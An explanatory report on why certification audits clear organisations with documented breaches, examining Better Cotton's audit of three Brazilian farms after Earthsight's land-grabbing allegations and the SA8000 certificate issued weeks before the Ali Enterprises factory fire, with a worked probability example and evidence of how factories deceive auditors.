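# Why certification audits clear organisations with documented breaches, and what makes an audit reliable

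## How a certification audit works and where a breach can be missed

In a certification audit, an outside firm checks whether an organisation meets a written standard. Some audits report no breach at an organisation where a fine, a court ruling or a published investigation has already documented one. For example, Better Cotton's *Summary of Findings of the Independent Audit* (2024) lists no breach at three Brazilian farms after the campaign group Earthsight alleged land grabbing.

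A documented breach is a violation recorded outside the audit. It matters a lot whether the record is proof of the violation or only an allegation.

### Who does what, and who pays

A certification scheme is an organisation that owns a standard and lets its members claim to meet it. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), uses "scheme" for the rules and "scheme owner" for the organisation behind them, but everyday usage calls both a scheme. The members are the farms, factories or companies that want to make the claim. An auditor is the outside firm or person who checks a member against the standard, and an auditing firm that also issues the certificate is a certification body. Buyers, such as clothing retailers, rely on the certificate because they cannot check every supplier themselves.

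An accreditation body examines the auditing firms themselves and approves those it finds competent and impartial. It does not routinely repeat their audits of members, so its approval of a firm is only indirect evidence that any one certificate is sound.

The member usually pays the auditor. Accredia (2020), Italy's accreditation body, treats it as well known that certification bodies live on fees from the clients they certify, and that this potentially threatens their impartiality. Its guidance on conflicts of interest bars certification bodies from advising anyone on setting up a management system, and makes them wait two years before certifying an organisation whose internal audits they have carried out. The guidance is much more lenient about fees. It accepts even a certification body with a single client if the body addresses this in its own risk analysis, though Accredia's assessors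 should then watch it more closely.

A member that pays for its audit can usually also choose the auditor. Choosing the auditor it expects to give the most favourable report is called auditor shopping. A buyer can also commission an audit of its supplier, which ISO classes as a second-party activity because the buyer has an interest in using the product. A third-party auditor has no such interest and is independent of the organisation under audit. In ISO's vocabulary, independence means freedom from another's control or authority, and a fee does not by itself remove it.

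### From application to certificate

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the international rules for bodies that certify management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to pursue its aims in areas such as quality, environmental protection and information security. According to ÚNMS SR's *Conformity assessment* (2015), the Slovak edition of these rules, certification demonstrates that a management system conforms to the requirements, can consistently achieve the organisation's own policy and objectives, and is effectively in place. Certification does not demonstrate that the organisation has broken no rule.

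IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a set of slides from another accreditation body, gives the steps in order. The member applies and names the sites and activities it wants the certificate to cover. If the certification body accepts the application, it works out how much auditor time it needs, taking account of the member's size, complexity and risks and the results of earlier audits. It sets the scope of the audit after discussion with the member. If the member does the same work at many sites, the certification body may visit only a sample, but it must record its reasons for the sampling plan. It agrees the dates with the member in advance and names the auditors early enough for the member to object to any of them.

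A first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors review the member's documents and judge whether the member is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they visit and examine whether the system works in practice by interviewing people, watching work and reading records. A guide accompanies each auditor unless the team leader and the member agree otherwise. The auditors see a sample of the available information, and their report must include a disclaimer stating this.

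If the auditors find that the member does not meet a requirement, they record a non-conformity, which is a formal finding against that specific requirement, with detailed evidence. They discuss it with the member to make sure the evidence is accurate, and record any disagreement they cannot resolve. The member must then analyse the cause and correct the problem.

Someone who did not take part in the audit decides whether to certify the member. Before that decision, the member must have closed any major non-conformity, but needs only a plan to correct minor ones. A member can therefore hold a valid certificate while known minor non-conformities remain open, and a buyer who sees only the certificate will not learn of them. The cycle lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year until the recertification audit in the third year. *Description of the certification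 process* (2026), from the German certification body TÜV NORD, gives the same sequence for more than a dozen standards, though individual schemes can depart from it.

### Audit, inspection, attestation and investigation

People use "audit" and "inspection" loosely, which causes some of the confusion about what a clearance means. ISO defines an audit as obtaining information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it meets requirements specified beforehand. It defines an inspection as an examination of the thing itself, in which the inspector may rely on professional judgement where the requirements are general. The two overlap, but roughly, an auditor of a factory's fire precautions might ask for the procedure and the drill records, while an inspector would try the exit doors.

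Attestation is the step after the checking: someone issues a statement that the requirements are fulfilled. Certification is attestation by a third party. ISO adds that the assurance in such a statement does not of itself amount to a contractual or other legal guarantee. (Accountants use the word for a whole engagement, in which an independent practitioner examines another party's claim and reports on it.)

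Investigators start from an event or an allegation and try to establish what happened. They can follow the evidence to a parent company, a different site or an earlier year, and public authorities may be able to compel people to answer. An auditor checks a list of requirements at a set of places in a fixed number of days. So an investigator and an auditor can both do their work properly at the same company and reach different conclusions.

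### Four conditions for a breach to reach the report

A breach appears in an audit report only if it falls within the scope of the audit and the auditor obtains evidence of it, judges it to be a non-conformity under the standard, and reports it. This list is used here to order the cases that follow and is not taken from a standard. Each case went wrong, or may have gone wrong, at one or more of these points.

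ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) define an audit's scope as its extent and boundaries, which generally include the locations, organisational units, activities and period covered. The choice of rules also limits what the audit checks. IAS notes that a management system audit is not a legal compliance audit. The auditor assesses whether the member's system is able to keep it within the law, not whether the member obeyed the law on a particular occasion. A certification body can take complaints and outside concerns into account when it draws up its audit programme, so an allegation can lead to a wider audit. It is not clear how often certification bodies do so.

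Even a breach well inside the audit's scope will not appear in the report if the auditor never comes across it. The basic reason, according to the 2018 edition of ISO's guidelines, is that auditors have limited time and resources and so work from samples. Sampling alone would miss breaches more or less at random, but agreeing dates in advance gives a member with something to hide the time to hide it. Audit evidence must also be verifiable, and documents are easier to verify than rumours. A permit or training record is easy to include, but the account of a worker who fears for her job, or of a neighbour nobody thought to interview, may be left out.

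An auditor who has evidence must still connect it to a requirement, which is often difficult. A standard may require "adequate" measures, or accept an official registration as proof that land use is lawful, so two competent auditors can reach different conclusions from the same facts. The auditor may also grade a serious problem as minor.

The auditor's fee matters most at the reporting stage. Under ISO's guidelines, auditors should report truthfully and accurately, including any significant obstacles and unresolved disagreements. An auditor who does so may lose the client, and may lose nothing by leaving a finding out unless somebody checks. One way to check is a backcheck, a second, independent measurement that shows whether the auditor reported accurately. Fees can also weaken earlier stages of the audit, for instance by making an auditor less inclined to ask for one more set of records.

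### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and estimate nothing about any real scheme. Suppose that a member has breached the standard. The chance that the breach lies within scope is 0.5. If it does, the chance that the auditor obtains evidence of it is 0.6. Given the evidence, the chance that the auditor judges it a non-conformity is 0.8, and given that judgement, the chance that the auditor reports it is 0.7. Because each figure is conditional on the step before, they can simply be multiplied:

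0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168

The audit reports about 17% of breaches, although no single step looks hopeless.

What should a buyer conclude from a clean report? Suppose that before the audit the buyer puts the chance of a breach at 30%, and that auditors never report a breach where there is none. A clean report can then come from a member with no breach (0.7) or from a member whose breach went unreported (0.3 × 0.832 = 0.2496). By Bayes' rule, the chance of a breach given a clean report is

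0.2496 ÷ (0.2496 + 0.7) ≈ 0.26

The audit has moved the buyer from 30% to about 26%. Now take a stronger audit, with a chance of 0.9 at every step. It reports 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66% of breaches, and a clean report lowers the chance of a breach to about 13%. The same calculation may be easier to follow as a count of 1,000 members:

| | Weaker audit | Stronger audit |
|---|---|---|
| Members with a breach | 300 | 300 |
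| Breach within scope | 150 | 270 |
| Auditor obtains evidence | 90 | 243 |
| Auditor judges it a non-conformity | 72 | 219 |
| Auditor reports it | 50 | 197 |
| Breach unreported | 250 | 103 |
| Members without a breach | 700 | 700 |
| All clean reports | 950 | 803 |
| Share of clean reports that hide a breach | 26% | 13% |

Even the stronger audit misses about a third of the breaches. Improving one step alone does little. If the auditors in the weaker audit became perfectly honest, so that the last chance rose from 0.7 to 1, they would report 24% of breaches, and a member with a clean report would still have about a 25% chance of having a breach. Assuming no false alarms makes the audit look slightly more reliable than it is. If auditors wrongly reported a breach at one in ten of the members without one, the chance of a breach after a clean report from the weaker audit would be 28% instead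 of 26%.

How likely a buyer should think a breach is after a clean report also depends heavily on how likely they thought it was before. A buyer who has read a court judgment and is 95% sure that a member is in breach of the standard should still be about 94% sure after a clean report from the weaker audit.

### When a clearance is correct

A false clearance is an audit result of "no breach" where a breach of the standard exists. An allegation can be on record without a breach for several reasons, so a clean report can be correct even when there is an allegation.

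The allegation may be false, or it may concern somebody else. For example, a campaign group may describe the conduct of a parent company or a neighbouring estate, while the certificate covers a single farm that had no part in it. The member may also have fixed the problem before the audit. Whether that is enough depends on the period the standard covers. If it covers only present conditions, a fire exit that has since been repaired complies, but if it forbids certain conduct after a given date, such as clearing forest, later good behaviour does not undo the breach.

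A clearance is harder to judge when the problem lies outside what the auditor checked. Suppose a member must meet the standard at ten sites, the auditor visits three, and there is a breach at one of the other seven. The auditor's statement about the three sites may be accurate, but a finding that the member meets the standard is still a false clearance. If the standard never applied to that site, the clearance is correct, even if a buyer learns little from it about the company as a whole. The clearance is also correct if the member's conduct is harmful, or even illegal, but the standard doesn't prohibit it. The fault then lies with the standard, so a better auditor would not have helped.

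### Safety frameworks of AI developers

An AI developer's safety framework is its published rules for testing its models for severe risks, such as helping someone build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and for responding if a model reaches set levels of danger. The promised responses might include tighter security, limits on who can use the model, or a delay in releasing it. A compliance review is an outside assessment of whether the developer follows these rules. It can fit the ordinary pattern of an audit, since under ISO's guidelines auditors can check an organisation against its own policies. Unlike in the schemes above, the developer wrote the standard itself and can rewrite it unless a law or contract prevents this.

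## Better Cotton in Brazil: three farms cleared after a land-grabbing investigation

Better Cotton, which cleared the three Brazilian farms, is the world's largest sustainability programme for cotton. It says its farmers harvested 5.47 million tonnes in the 2022–23 season, 22% of world production. Brazil grows more of this cotton than any other country.

On 11 April 2024 Earthsight, a British non-profit, published a year-long investigation of two large Brazilian producers, SLC Agrícola and the Horita Group. Better Cotton had already hired an outside firm, Peterson, to look into the same allegations. On 23 April it published a summary of Peterson's audit, which covered seven allegations at three farms and found no non-compliance on any of them. The summary gives a reason for each finding, so readers can check how well the reasons support the findings.

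### The allegations and the official record

SLC Agrícola is Brazil's largest cotton producer and the Horita Group is its sixth largest. Both farm in western Bahia state, in the Cerrado, a savannah that has lost about half its native vegetation, mostly to agriculture. Earthsight's investigators used satellite images, land titles, court files and shipment records for the report *Fashion Crimes*, and posed as foreign investors at trade fairs. They traced cotton from the two companies to clothing manufacturers that supply H&M and Zara. Most of the report is about two land disputes.

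One is about Estrondo, an estate of roughly 320,000 hectares. Bahia's attorney general sued in 2018 to recover it as public land, and argued in a 2021 court filing that its titles showed clear evidence of illegality. According to Earthsight, the Horita Group farms about a third of the estate. Estrondo's managers say no land grabbing ever took place, and the Horita Group denies owning property there.

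The other is about Capão do Modesto, where around 80 families live by herding cattle and gathering wild plants. Brazilian law requires a farm in the Cerrado to keep at least 20% of its area under native vegetation as a "legal reserve", though the reserve can sometimes be elsewhere. Campaigners say agribusinesses claimed the community's land as their reserves, which restricted the families' use of it and let the companies clear more of their own farms. They call this "green land grabbing". Earthsight found that the Horita Group had bought a property there, Fazenda Alegre, as the reserve for its cotton farm Sagarana, nearly 150 km away. It also linked SLC's leased cotton farm, Paysandu, to a reserve at Capão called Tabuleiro VII. The Horita Group denies that Fazenda Alegre overlaps public or community land, and SLC denies that Tabuleiro VII has any connection with its farms.

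The courts had not settled the dispute. In December 2022 the attorney general asked a court to suspend and eventually cancel every title overlapping Capão do Modesto, which he called one of Bahia's most serious land-grabbing cases. In May 2023 a local judge blocked the titles. But a month earlier, in a separate case, a high court judge had sided with the landowners and treated the matter as an invasion of private property by a small group of people. The community appealed that ruling.

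The fines are better established. Ibama, the federal environmental agency, issued 21 fines totalling about US$4.5 million against two of the Horita Group's owners between 2002 and 2019. The group told Earthsight that the authorities had ruled almost all of them unsubstantiated. Earthsight checked Ibama's database and concluded that at least two thirds were still in force or had led to payment. Ibama has also fined SLC more than US$250,000 since 2008 for infractions at its cotton farms in western Bahia. SLC says it has appealed against every fine.

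Ibama can also embargo land, which bars the owner from using it commercially. In 2018 it embargoed two airstrips at Timbaúba, a Horita cotton farm, and in 2019 it embargoed more than 250 hectares of Sagarana. The Sagarana embargo has since ended.

Earthsight also reported intimidation and violence against residents of both areas, allegedly by armed guards working for landowners. It reported that Walter Horita, one of the Horita Group's owners, was a suspect in a federal police investigation into the sale of court rulings. The group says that prosecutors at the federal high court have not charged him.

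### What Peterson examined

In Brazil, Better Cotton relies on the Responsible Brazilian Cotton programme (ABR), which it recognises as equivalent to its own standard. ABR belongs to Abrapa, the Brazilian cotton growers' association. So when Earthsight sent its allegations in 2023, before publishing them, Better Cotton first asked Abrapa to investigate. Abrapa replied that the companies' most recent third-party audits had found no non-compliance on the farms. This reply was circular, because Earthsight's complaint was that the existing checks had missed serious problems.

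Better Cotton then decided it needed further research and told Earthsight that an independent auditor would carry out "enhanced verification visits". The companies would lose their licences if evidence of non-compliance emerged, it said. Fashion Dive, a trade publication, dates Peterson's audit to September 2023. Better Cotton says it received the results on 11 April 2024, the day Earthsight published.

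The audit covered Paysandu, Sagarana and Timbaúba. Better Cotton (2024) confirmed that all three held licences for the 2022–23 season, and counted 19 licensed farms in the two groups. It said the other farms in Earthsight's allegations had no licence at the time.

It is unclear which farms were certified. Both companies told Earthsight that all their cotton was certified, while Abrapa listed 14 of their farms in Bahia. Earthsight maintains that Horita's Centúria farm, on the Estrondo estate, was certified. If that is right, the audit left out a certified farm on some of the most heavily contested land in the investigation.

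Two other limits on scope matter more because nobody disputes them. Peterson did not assess the companies that own or operate the farms, since both standards apply only to farm operations and cotton production. The scheme also excluded Fazenda Alegre from the audit because it had no licence. But according to Earthsight, Fazenda Alegre was the reserve that allowed Sagarana to meet its legal obligation. An auditor could hardly decide whether Sagarana had taken part in green land grabbing without establishing who had the right to Fazenda Alegre's land.

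Peterson used maps, satellite images, official documents, published literature and interviews. Better Cotton lists the interviewees as the two accused companies, Horita and SLC; Abrapa, the association that owned the standard; and Better Cotton itself, the client. The list includes no residents, prosecutors or land-agency officials. The summary also doesn't mention a visit to any of the farms, though visits have a weakness too, since managers can stage what an auditor sees.

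### Seven findings and the reasons for them

The reasons below come from the summary that Better Cotton published. Peterson's conclusion was the same in every case: no non-compliance.

| Allegation | Reason for the finding |
|---|---|
| Violation of land rights | The farms have an active entry in the Rural Environmental Registry and are under no Ibama embargo |
| Green land grabbing | The ABR indicators are sufficient to ensure that certified farms have a legal reserve, which may lawfully lie outside the property |
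| Illegal deforestation | The farms hold Ibama certificates showing no embargoed areas, and the ABR indicators are sufficient to ensure lawful conversion |
| Irregular aerial spraying (Horita only) | The complaint contains no objective evidence of spraying within the legal distances, and there was no embargo |
| Coercion of traditional communities | The farms are far from Capão do Modesto, and channels for dialogue with the local community exist |
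| Harm to biodiversity | The farms are far from a named conservation area |
| Intentional arson | Documents and interviews show that SLC does not burn crop residues, and the farms have fire-monitoring systems |

The finding on land rights is the most important and has weak support. Landowners supply their own information to the Rural Environmental Registry, which Better Cotton describes as "a self-declaratory database of rural properties". An entry shows that somebody has declared the land, so a farm with a fraudulent title could also have an active entry. ISPN, a Brazilian conservation group, told Earthsight that a proper check would involve consulting notary offices, the national rural cadastre, the state and federal land agencies, and any lawsuits over ownership (*Revealed*, 2024). Such a check should have turned up the attorney general's lawsuit. Better Cotton said it could not comment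 on legal investigations into landowners, which is a reasonable position for a press office but a poor basis for an audit finding of no breach.

The absence of an embargo is also limited evidence that a farm has obeyed the law. Ibama may never have found the farm's violations, or an earlier embargo may have ended, as at Sagarana. Ibama embargoes concern environmental law, so the absence of one is little guide to who owns the land. Better Cotton had a stronger answer on deforestation, because the fines dated from years before the farms joined the scheme.

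On green land grabbing, the summary gives no facts about any of the three farms. Peterson reasoned that the ABR indicators ensure a lawful reserve and that the reserve may lie outside the farm. Earthsight accepts that off-site reserves have been legal for decades, but its allegation was about particular reserves on land that the state says is public. Peterson's general description of the rules does not address that allegation.

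Two of the findings rely heavily on distance. Sagarana is far from Capão do Modesto, as Earthsight also reports, but this does not rebut the alleged connection between them, which was the reserve. In the biodiversity finding, Peterson described Sagarana as far removed from the Recanto das Araras de Terra Ronca conservation area. Yet Earthsight reports that Ibama imposed the 2019 embargo because genetically modified cotton was growing in that area's buffer zone. It is hard to see how both descriptions can be right unless the embargoed field was a long way from the rest of the farm, and the summary gives no distance that would help to decide.

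Peterson said the complaint lacked objective evidence on spraying. That puts the burden of proof on the complainant, although Better Cotton had hired Peterson to investigate. Earthsight did have some evidence. Its flight data showed at least ten landings and take-offs at the embargoed Timbaúba airstrips between May 2021 and July 2023. Better Cotton replied that the embargoes had ended in 2018, which would make the flights legal. But when Earthsight asked the Horita Group about the flights, it acknowledged the embargoes, said its use of the airstrips had been legal, and pointed to a licence dated August 2023 for one of the airstrips. That answer would be odd if the embargoes had ended five years earlier, but it does not prove that they were still in force. Ibama's record of when it lifted them would show whether they were.

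The arson finding is narrower than Earthsight's allegation because a company that never burns crop residues could still burn native vegetation. Earthsight's satellite analysis showed repeated fires and forest loss in areas set aside for conservation on SLC's cotton farms. SLC attributed the fires to natural causes. However, satellite images cannot show who lit a fire, and the audit's three farms did not include those for which Earthsight gave the most detail. This allegation was probably the weakest of the seven even before the audit.

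Corruption was not among the seven, but the summary covers it briefly. For the two Horita farms, the summary relies on a certificate from the soy scheme RTRS, which has anti-corruption requirements. For Paysandu, it relies on SLC's own internal measures. Neither is a good way to check what a company's owners did in a courthouse several hundred kilometres away.

### The Brazilian standard and its pass mark

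To sell its cotton as Better Cotton, a Brazilian farm must meet at least 155 of ABR's 183 indicators (about 85%) and several additional requirements, and apply for the Better Cotton licence. A farm can therefore fail up to 28 indicators and still qualify, provided none of them is also an additional requirement.

The pass mark did not affect the outcome here, because Peterson found no non-compliance on any of the relevant indicators. But the pass mark does leave a clothing company unsure which indicators a licensed farm failed, and most buyers would be far more concerned about a failure on land use than one in record keeping.

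Earthsight suggested that Abrapa may have found nothing because of flaws in the standard. Better Cotton's standard at the time did not require a farm to demonstrate a legal right to its land, and did not ban cotton grown on land cleared illegally before certification. Farms converting native vegetation were supposed to obtain the consent of affected communities, but the checklist for large farms had no specific indicator for this. It recommended that auditors ask the company whether it had followed the rules.

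If that was all the standard required, Peterson could have cleared a farm on stolen land without making a mistake. But Better Cotton did not rely on this defence. It maintained that the farms' use and conversion of land complied with national legislation, and that they therefore met the ABR standard. Lawful use was part of that claim, and Peterson had little evidence for it, so the land-rights finding looks unsupported. Whether it is also false depends on court cases that were still open.

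According to Better Cotton, Peterson also found gaps in the standard and recommended that ABR pay more attention to community needs and the cultural value of land, prevent conversion of areas with high conservation value, and do more to ensure that producers are not engaged in corruption. Earthsight had criticised the scheme over similar issues.

### Criticism and what Better Cotton conceded

Earthsight told Fashion Dive that the audit was "so flawed as to be almost worthless", mainly because it ignored the companies behind the farms. A Better Cotton spokesperson replied that only the three farms were certified at the time, but agreed that producers need wider scrutiny than a farm-level standard provides.

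Better Cotton conceded much of this in the summary. It acknowledged that large commercial farms, whose owners and operations extend well beyond cotton, may fall outside its standards and could compromise its mission. It also said that audits may not always detect land conversion from before a farm began growing cotton, and that a farm-level standard could lack direct influence over deforestation and insecure land rights. A buyer who read those passages would have a fairly accurate idea of how little the clearance covered, but the accompanying press release put "no breach of standards" first.

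Two months later, Better Cotton admitted that the audit had not included contact with the affected communities. In April 2024 it had stated that engagement with them was under way and that it was waiting for the auditors' insights, but Earthsight then learned from local organisations that the auditors had not contacted anyone at Capão do Modesto. Better Cotton said it would hire a consultant to interview the communities by August. Earthsight called the April statement a lie. The statement was wrong, but the admission does not show whether anyone at Better Cotton knew that when they published it.

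The audit left out residents, who were the most likely source of evidence on coercion. Residents may be mistaken or, like the companies, have an interest in the outcome, but the auditor could have compared the two accounts. Peterson instead concluded that "channels" for dialogue existed, without asking the people meant to use them.

Earthsight also objected to Abrapa's role. The association exists to promote cotton growers' interests, its president is a grower, and a member of the Horita family sits on its councils. Abrapa replied that third-party auditors, not the association, approve, issue and revoke the certificates. The farms pay those auditors, a separate problem discussed in the section on pollution audits in Gujarat. In a letter to Earthsight, Abrapa (2024) also said that farms could lose their accreditation if the new audit identified non-conformities, and that it would support producers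 in lawsuits over proven damage from false or mistaken publications. Earthsight has since described this as a threat to sue. The letter is more conditional, but it is unlikely to reassure critics that Abrapa was neutral.

Better Cotton, rather than the farms, hired Peterson, but the scheme had a financial interest of its own. Earthsight reports that Better Cotton's retail members pay a membership fee plus a fee based on how much Better Cotton they buy. Brazil supplied 42% of that cotton in 2022, and H&M and Zara's owner, Inditex, were by far the largest users. A finding against two of Brazil's biggest producers could have reduced the supply on which the fees depend and embarrassed the members who pay most. There is no evidence that this influenced Peterson's findings, but it is a reason to look more closely at the scheme's decisions about what to examine and whom to interview.

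A former employee also alleged to Earthsight that staff had altered trading data to make the volumes of Better Cotton match. Better Cotton denied that staff can change data on its platform. The allegation comes from one anonymous source and is not directly relevant to the Brazilian audit.

### What has changed since 2024

In response, Better Cotton promised to extend its due diligence to the large companies that own cotton farms, which would address the biggest gap in the scope of Peterson's audit. It also announced periodic cross-checks in countries where it relies on a partner's standard, and said that by the end of 2025 it would have a system to trace cotton back to the gin, the plant that separates fibre from seed. Earthsight considers tracing to the gin inadequate because one gin can take cotton from many farms, and the alleged abuses happen on the farms.

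Abrapa also had to align ABR with version 3.0 of Better Cotton's standard to keep ABR's recognition. The new version puts more weight on land conversion, grievance procedures and workers' rights, and bans cotton grown on land converted from natural ecosystems after December 2019. Earthsight objects that the ban does not cover earlier illegal clearing, and that the requirement to comply with local law is vague and does not mention land ownership or land disputes. If Earthsight is right, an auditor could still pass a farm under the new rules while its title is being disputed in court.

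Better Cotton has also moved to certification by accredited third parties. This changes who decides on licences in countries where the scheme used to do so itself. It probably changes less in Brazil, where, according to Abrapa, outside auditors were already making those decisions when they certified the three farms.

*Better Cotton Remains in Denial a Year after Brazil Scandal Investigation*, an article in the trade magazine texfash, describes the update Better Cotton published on its action plan in March 2025. The scheme reported that two independent reviews had confirmed no breaches of its standard on licensed farms, and that it had engaged directly with local communities. It was still planning the due diligence on companies and intended to work closely with Abrapa to develop it.

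Earthsight welcomed the idea of checking companies but not the choice of partner, and pointed out that the update did not mention land grabbing. Better Cotton replied that it could not comment on ongoing legal proceedings and that it had renewed the partnership on condition that Abrapa realigned its standard. A year after the original report, the two sides still disagreed about whether there had been any breaches to find.

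Some outside evidence against the Horita Group has emerged in the meantime. Earthsight reported in June 2024 that Brazil's Superior Court of Justice had recognised the right of traditional communities to occupy a particular area within Estrondo. Peterson did not examine that estate, so the ruling does not contradict any of the seven findings.

### Is the pattern wider?

One disputed audit can't show how often certification misses breaches. *Deforestation Inc.* (2023), an investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), covered the whole forest products industry, including timber and paper. Reporters reviewed inspection records, data on environmental violations and court filings from at least 50 countries, and found more than 340 certified companies that communities, environmental groups, government agencies or others had accused of environmental crimes or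 other wrongdoing since 1998. About 50 of these companies held sustainability certificates when they were fined or convicted.

The figure of 50 is more useful because it comes from official decisions and not only from accusations. It shows that forestry companies can also hold valid certificates despite documented breaches, but not how common this is. Forest certification schemes have issued tens of thousands of certificates, and ICIJ started from companies with an accusation against them, so there is no way to calculate the share of certified companies that broke the rules. Some of the offences may have fallen outside the standard or the certified site, as Better Cotton says of the farms in Bahia, but the count also misses any violation that nobody recorded.

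Finding out whether members of a scheme behave better requires comparing them with non-members. Andrew King and Michael Lenox did this for Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). The American chemical industry's main trade association set up the programme in 1989 and required its members to adopt environmental and safety practices. King and Lenox weighted by toxicity the toxic emissions that plants reported to the US government from 1987 to 1996, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

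They found that the firms that joined tended to be dirtier than comparable firms that stayed out, so a chemical buyer who took membership as a sign of a cleaner supplier would, on average, have been wrong. Attracting dirtier firms would not alone count against the programme, since they have the most room to improve, but members did not improve faster after it began, and there was evidence that they improved more slowly than non-members.

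The study has limits as evidence about audits. The companies reported their own emissions, and the firms that joined may have differed from the others in ways the comparison did not capture. More importantly, Responsible Care did not require outside audits in those years, and the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply. King and Lenox thought this lack of penalties probably explained the result. Their findings are therefore a reason not to rely on membership where nobody checks or punishes members, but they do not show how much a competent outside auditor would have helped.

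## Factory labour audits: a certificate weeks before a fatal fire, and what audit records show

The Brazilian dispute was about land titles that the courts were still examining. Factory auditors check some things that are much easier to settle, such as whether an emergency exit opens. Yet in 2012 a clothing factory in Karachi received a certificate for its working conditions three weeks before a fire in which locked exits trapped workers. Research on tens of thousands of other factory audits suggests that managers often stage what auditors see, and that the number of violations in a report depends partly on who did the audit and who paid for it.

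### The fire at Ali Enterprises

The factory, Ali Enterprises, sold mainly to the German retailer KiK. On 20 August 2012 it obtained an SA8000 certificate from RINA, an Italian certification body. The non-profit Social Accountability International (SAI) owns SA8000, a standard for working conditions, including safety, health and wages. The factory burned on 11 September. SAI's *Q & A* (2012) put the deaths at nearly 300. Later accounts, such as ECCHR's *OECD complaint against Italian auditor RINA* (2018), put them at more than 250.

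*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), drawing on *New York Times* reporting, describes locked emergency exits and barred windows that trapped some of the workers, and calls these clear violations of SA8000. Shahzad Ali, however, escaped by jumping from a mezzanine window and fractured his leg. He put the drop at 30 to 40 feet in testimony published by Clean Clothes Campaign, which campaigns for garment workers.

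A Pakistani court later convicted men of starting the fire deliberately. No labour auditor could have foreseen arson, so it would be unfair to blame the certificate for the fire itself. But workers need a way out however a fire starts, and the convictions do not explain why the exits were locked.

The certificate was probably a false clearance, though the state of the building on the day of the fire does not quite prove it. The auditors had visited in June and July, so their evidence was at least six weeks old. The exits may have been open during those visits, since locking a door takes only seconds, but bars on windows are harder to put up and take down. Aleem Ahmed, who had worked at the factory for five years, gave another reason to doubt what the auditors saw. He told Clean Clothes Campaign that the factory installed fire extinguishers only on the days when auditors came.

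### Who visited the factory

RINA issued the certificate, but nobody from RINA ever visited the factory, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case*. RINA had subcontracted the audit to another company, RI&CA. This is compatible with SAI's press statement, reported in Newsline's *When Foreign Watchdogs Fail*, that two inspectors visited before RINA issued the certificate.

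The subcontracting made accreditation a weaker safeguard. SAI does not inspect factories itself. A related organisation, Social Accountability Accreditation Services, accredits the certification bodies that do, and it had accredited RINA but not RI&CA. Buyers who relied on the accreditation were therefore relying on a check of RINA, although RI&CA's staff had done the audit. Clean Clothes Campaign adds that RI&CA had an unusually high rate of approvals in Pakistan. A high rate doesn't prove careless auditing, since a firm may happen to have good clients, but it gave RINA a reason to repeat some of RI&CA's audits itself.

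SAI and the accreditation body began investigating after the fire, and on 16 September SAI announced that RINA had voluntarily suspended all its SA8000 auditing in Pakistan.

In 2018 the human rights organisation ECCHR and seven other groups filed a complaint against RINA with the Italian government's contact point for the OECD guidelines. The guidelines set standards of conduct for multinational companies, and each contact point handles complaints about alleged breaches, usually by offering mediation. ECCHR alleged that RINA could have prevented hundreds of deaths by doing its work properly. Just Style's *Auditing firm RINA defends actions over fatal Ali Enterprises fire* (2018) reported that RINA defended its actions against the allegation that it had ignored "fatal flaws" in the factory's safety systems.

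Campaigners also argue, in a statement carried by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan*, that the certificate itself did harm, because neither the owners nor KiK had an incentive to improve a factory certified as safe. This is plausible, but it assumes somebody would otherwise have improved it. If KiK would have bought the same clothes from an uncertified factory without asking questions, the certificate made little difference to the workers.

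### How a factory controls what an auditor sees

Managers have good reason to prepare for an audit. In Type Investigations' *The Factory Oversight Industry Protects Profits, Not People* (2020), an interviewee named Kishore talks about life as a factory manager in India. The article summarises his description of SA8000 certification as a near guarantee of orders. A factory that fails an audit can lose its customers, and hiding a problem is often cheaper than fixing it.

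*Hidden Harm* (2021), by the non-profit Transparentem, describes in detail how factories hide breaches from auditors. Transparentem's investigators have interviewed hundreds of garment workers in India, Malaysia and Myanmar since 2016, always away from the workplace and without the employer's knowledge. Workers at most of the nearly 20 factories and spinning mills in its recent investigations described at least one attempt to deceive auditors.

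The interviews are good evidence of how factories deceive auditors but much weaker evidence of how often it happens, and they do not show that most factories in these countries do it. The investigators did not ask every worker a standard set of questions about audits, and the subject often came up while workers were talking about something else. Some workers had seen none of what their colleagues described. Three manufacturing groups in India, one factory in Myanmar and one in Malaysia denied the findings.

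Factories start preparing when they learn the audit date. In the audits Short and colleagues studied, suppliers had several weeks' notice of an announced visit. Some of the changes managers make in that time are cheap and quick to reverse. A worker in Myanmar said she had to wear a mask against down feathers only when auditors were due. Another said her factory stocked medicine in the clinic and soap in the bathrooms only for auditors' visits.

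Managers also keep workers out of auditors' sight. At almost every site Transparentem investigated in India and Myanmar, interviewees said that young workers hid or stayed away during audits. Both countries allow some adolescents to work, but restrict their hours and ban night work. At one Indian mill, several workers said that staff locked everyone under 18 in a room until the auditors had left. A worker elsewhere in India remembered waiting in a cellar until after her shift should have ended. In Myanmar, young workers who lived too far away to go home sheltered under container trucks in the street. One said that her manager had put her on night shifts because auditors came by day.

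Some documents are false before the worker arrives at the factory. Several young workers in India said that their employer, or the training centre that found them the job, had changed the birth dates on their identity papers. Transparentem compared birth dates in several factories' state insurance records with those on school certificates and genuine identity cards, and found that the insurance records overstated workers' ages by one to six years. At one factory, it collected more than 150 medical certificates of age. All but one of the workers it interviewed there were younger than their certificates stated. The company denied trying to mislead auditors.

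A factory can also keep two sets of books, one for running the business and one for visitors. After a Transparentem investigation, auditors sent by buyers found that an Indian manufacturer had used a double system to hide workers' hours from earlier auditors. The manufacturer said the second set was a precaution against faults in its attendance system. The case also shows that auditors can detect a second set of books when they have reason to look for it.

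False evidence can originate far from the factory, as it did with recruitment fees in Malaysia. Many buyers forbid suppliers to employ migrants who have paid for their jobs. The owner of two factories tried to check for such payments, partly by asking for videotaped interviews with workers. Nearly all the Bangladeshi workers whom Transparentem interviewed said that recruitment agents had forced them to lie on camera. One had already paid 140,000 taka (about $1,650) when he stated that he had paid nothing. He said that when workers protested, the agents threatened to cancel the flight of anyone who refused. An auditor at the factory would have seen a recording of a worker denying that he had paid a fee.

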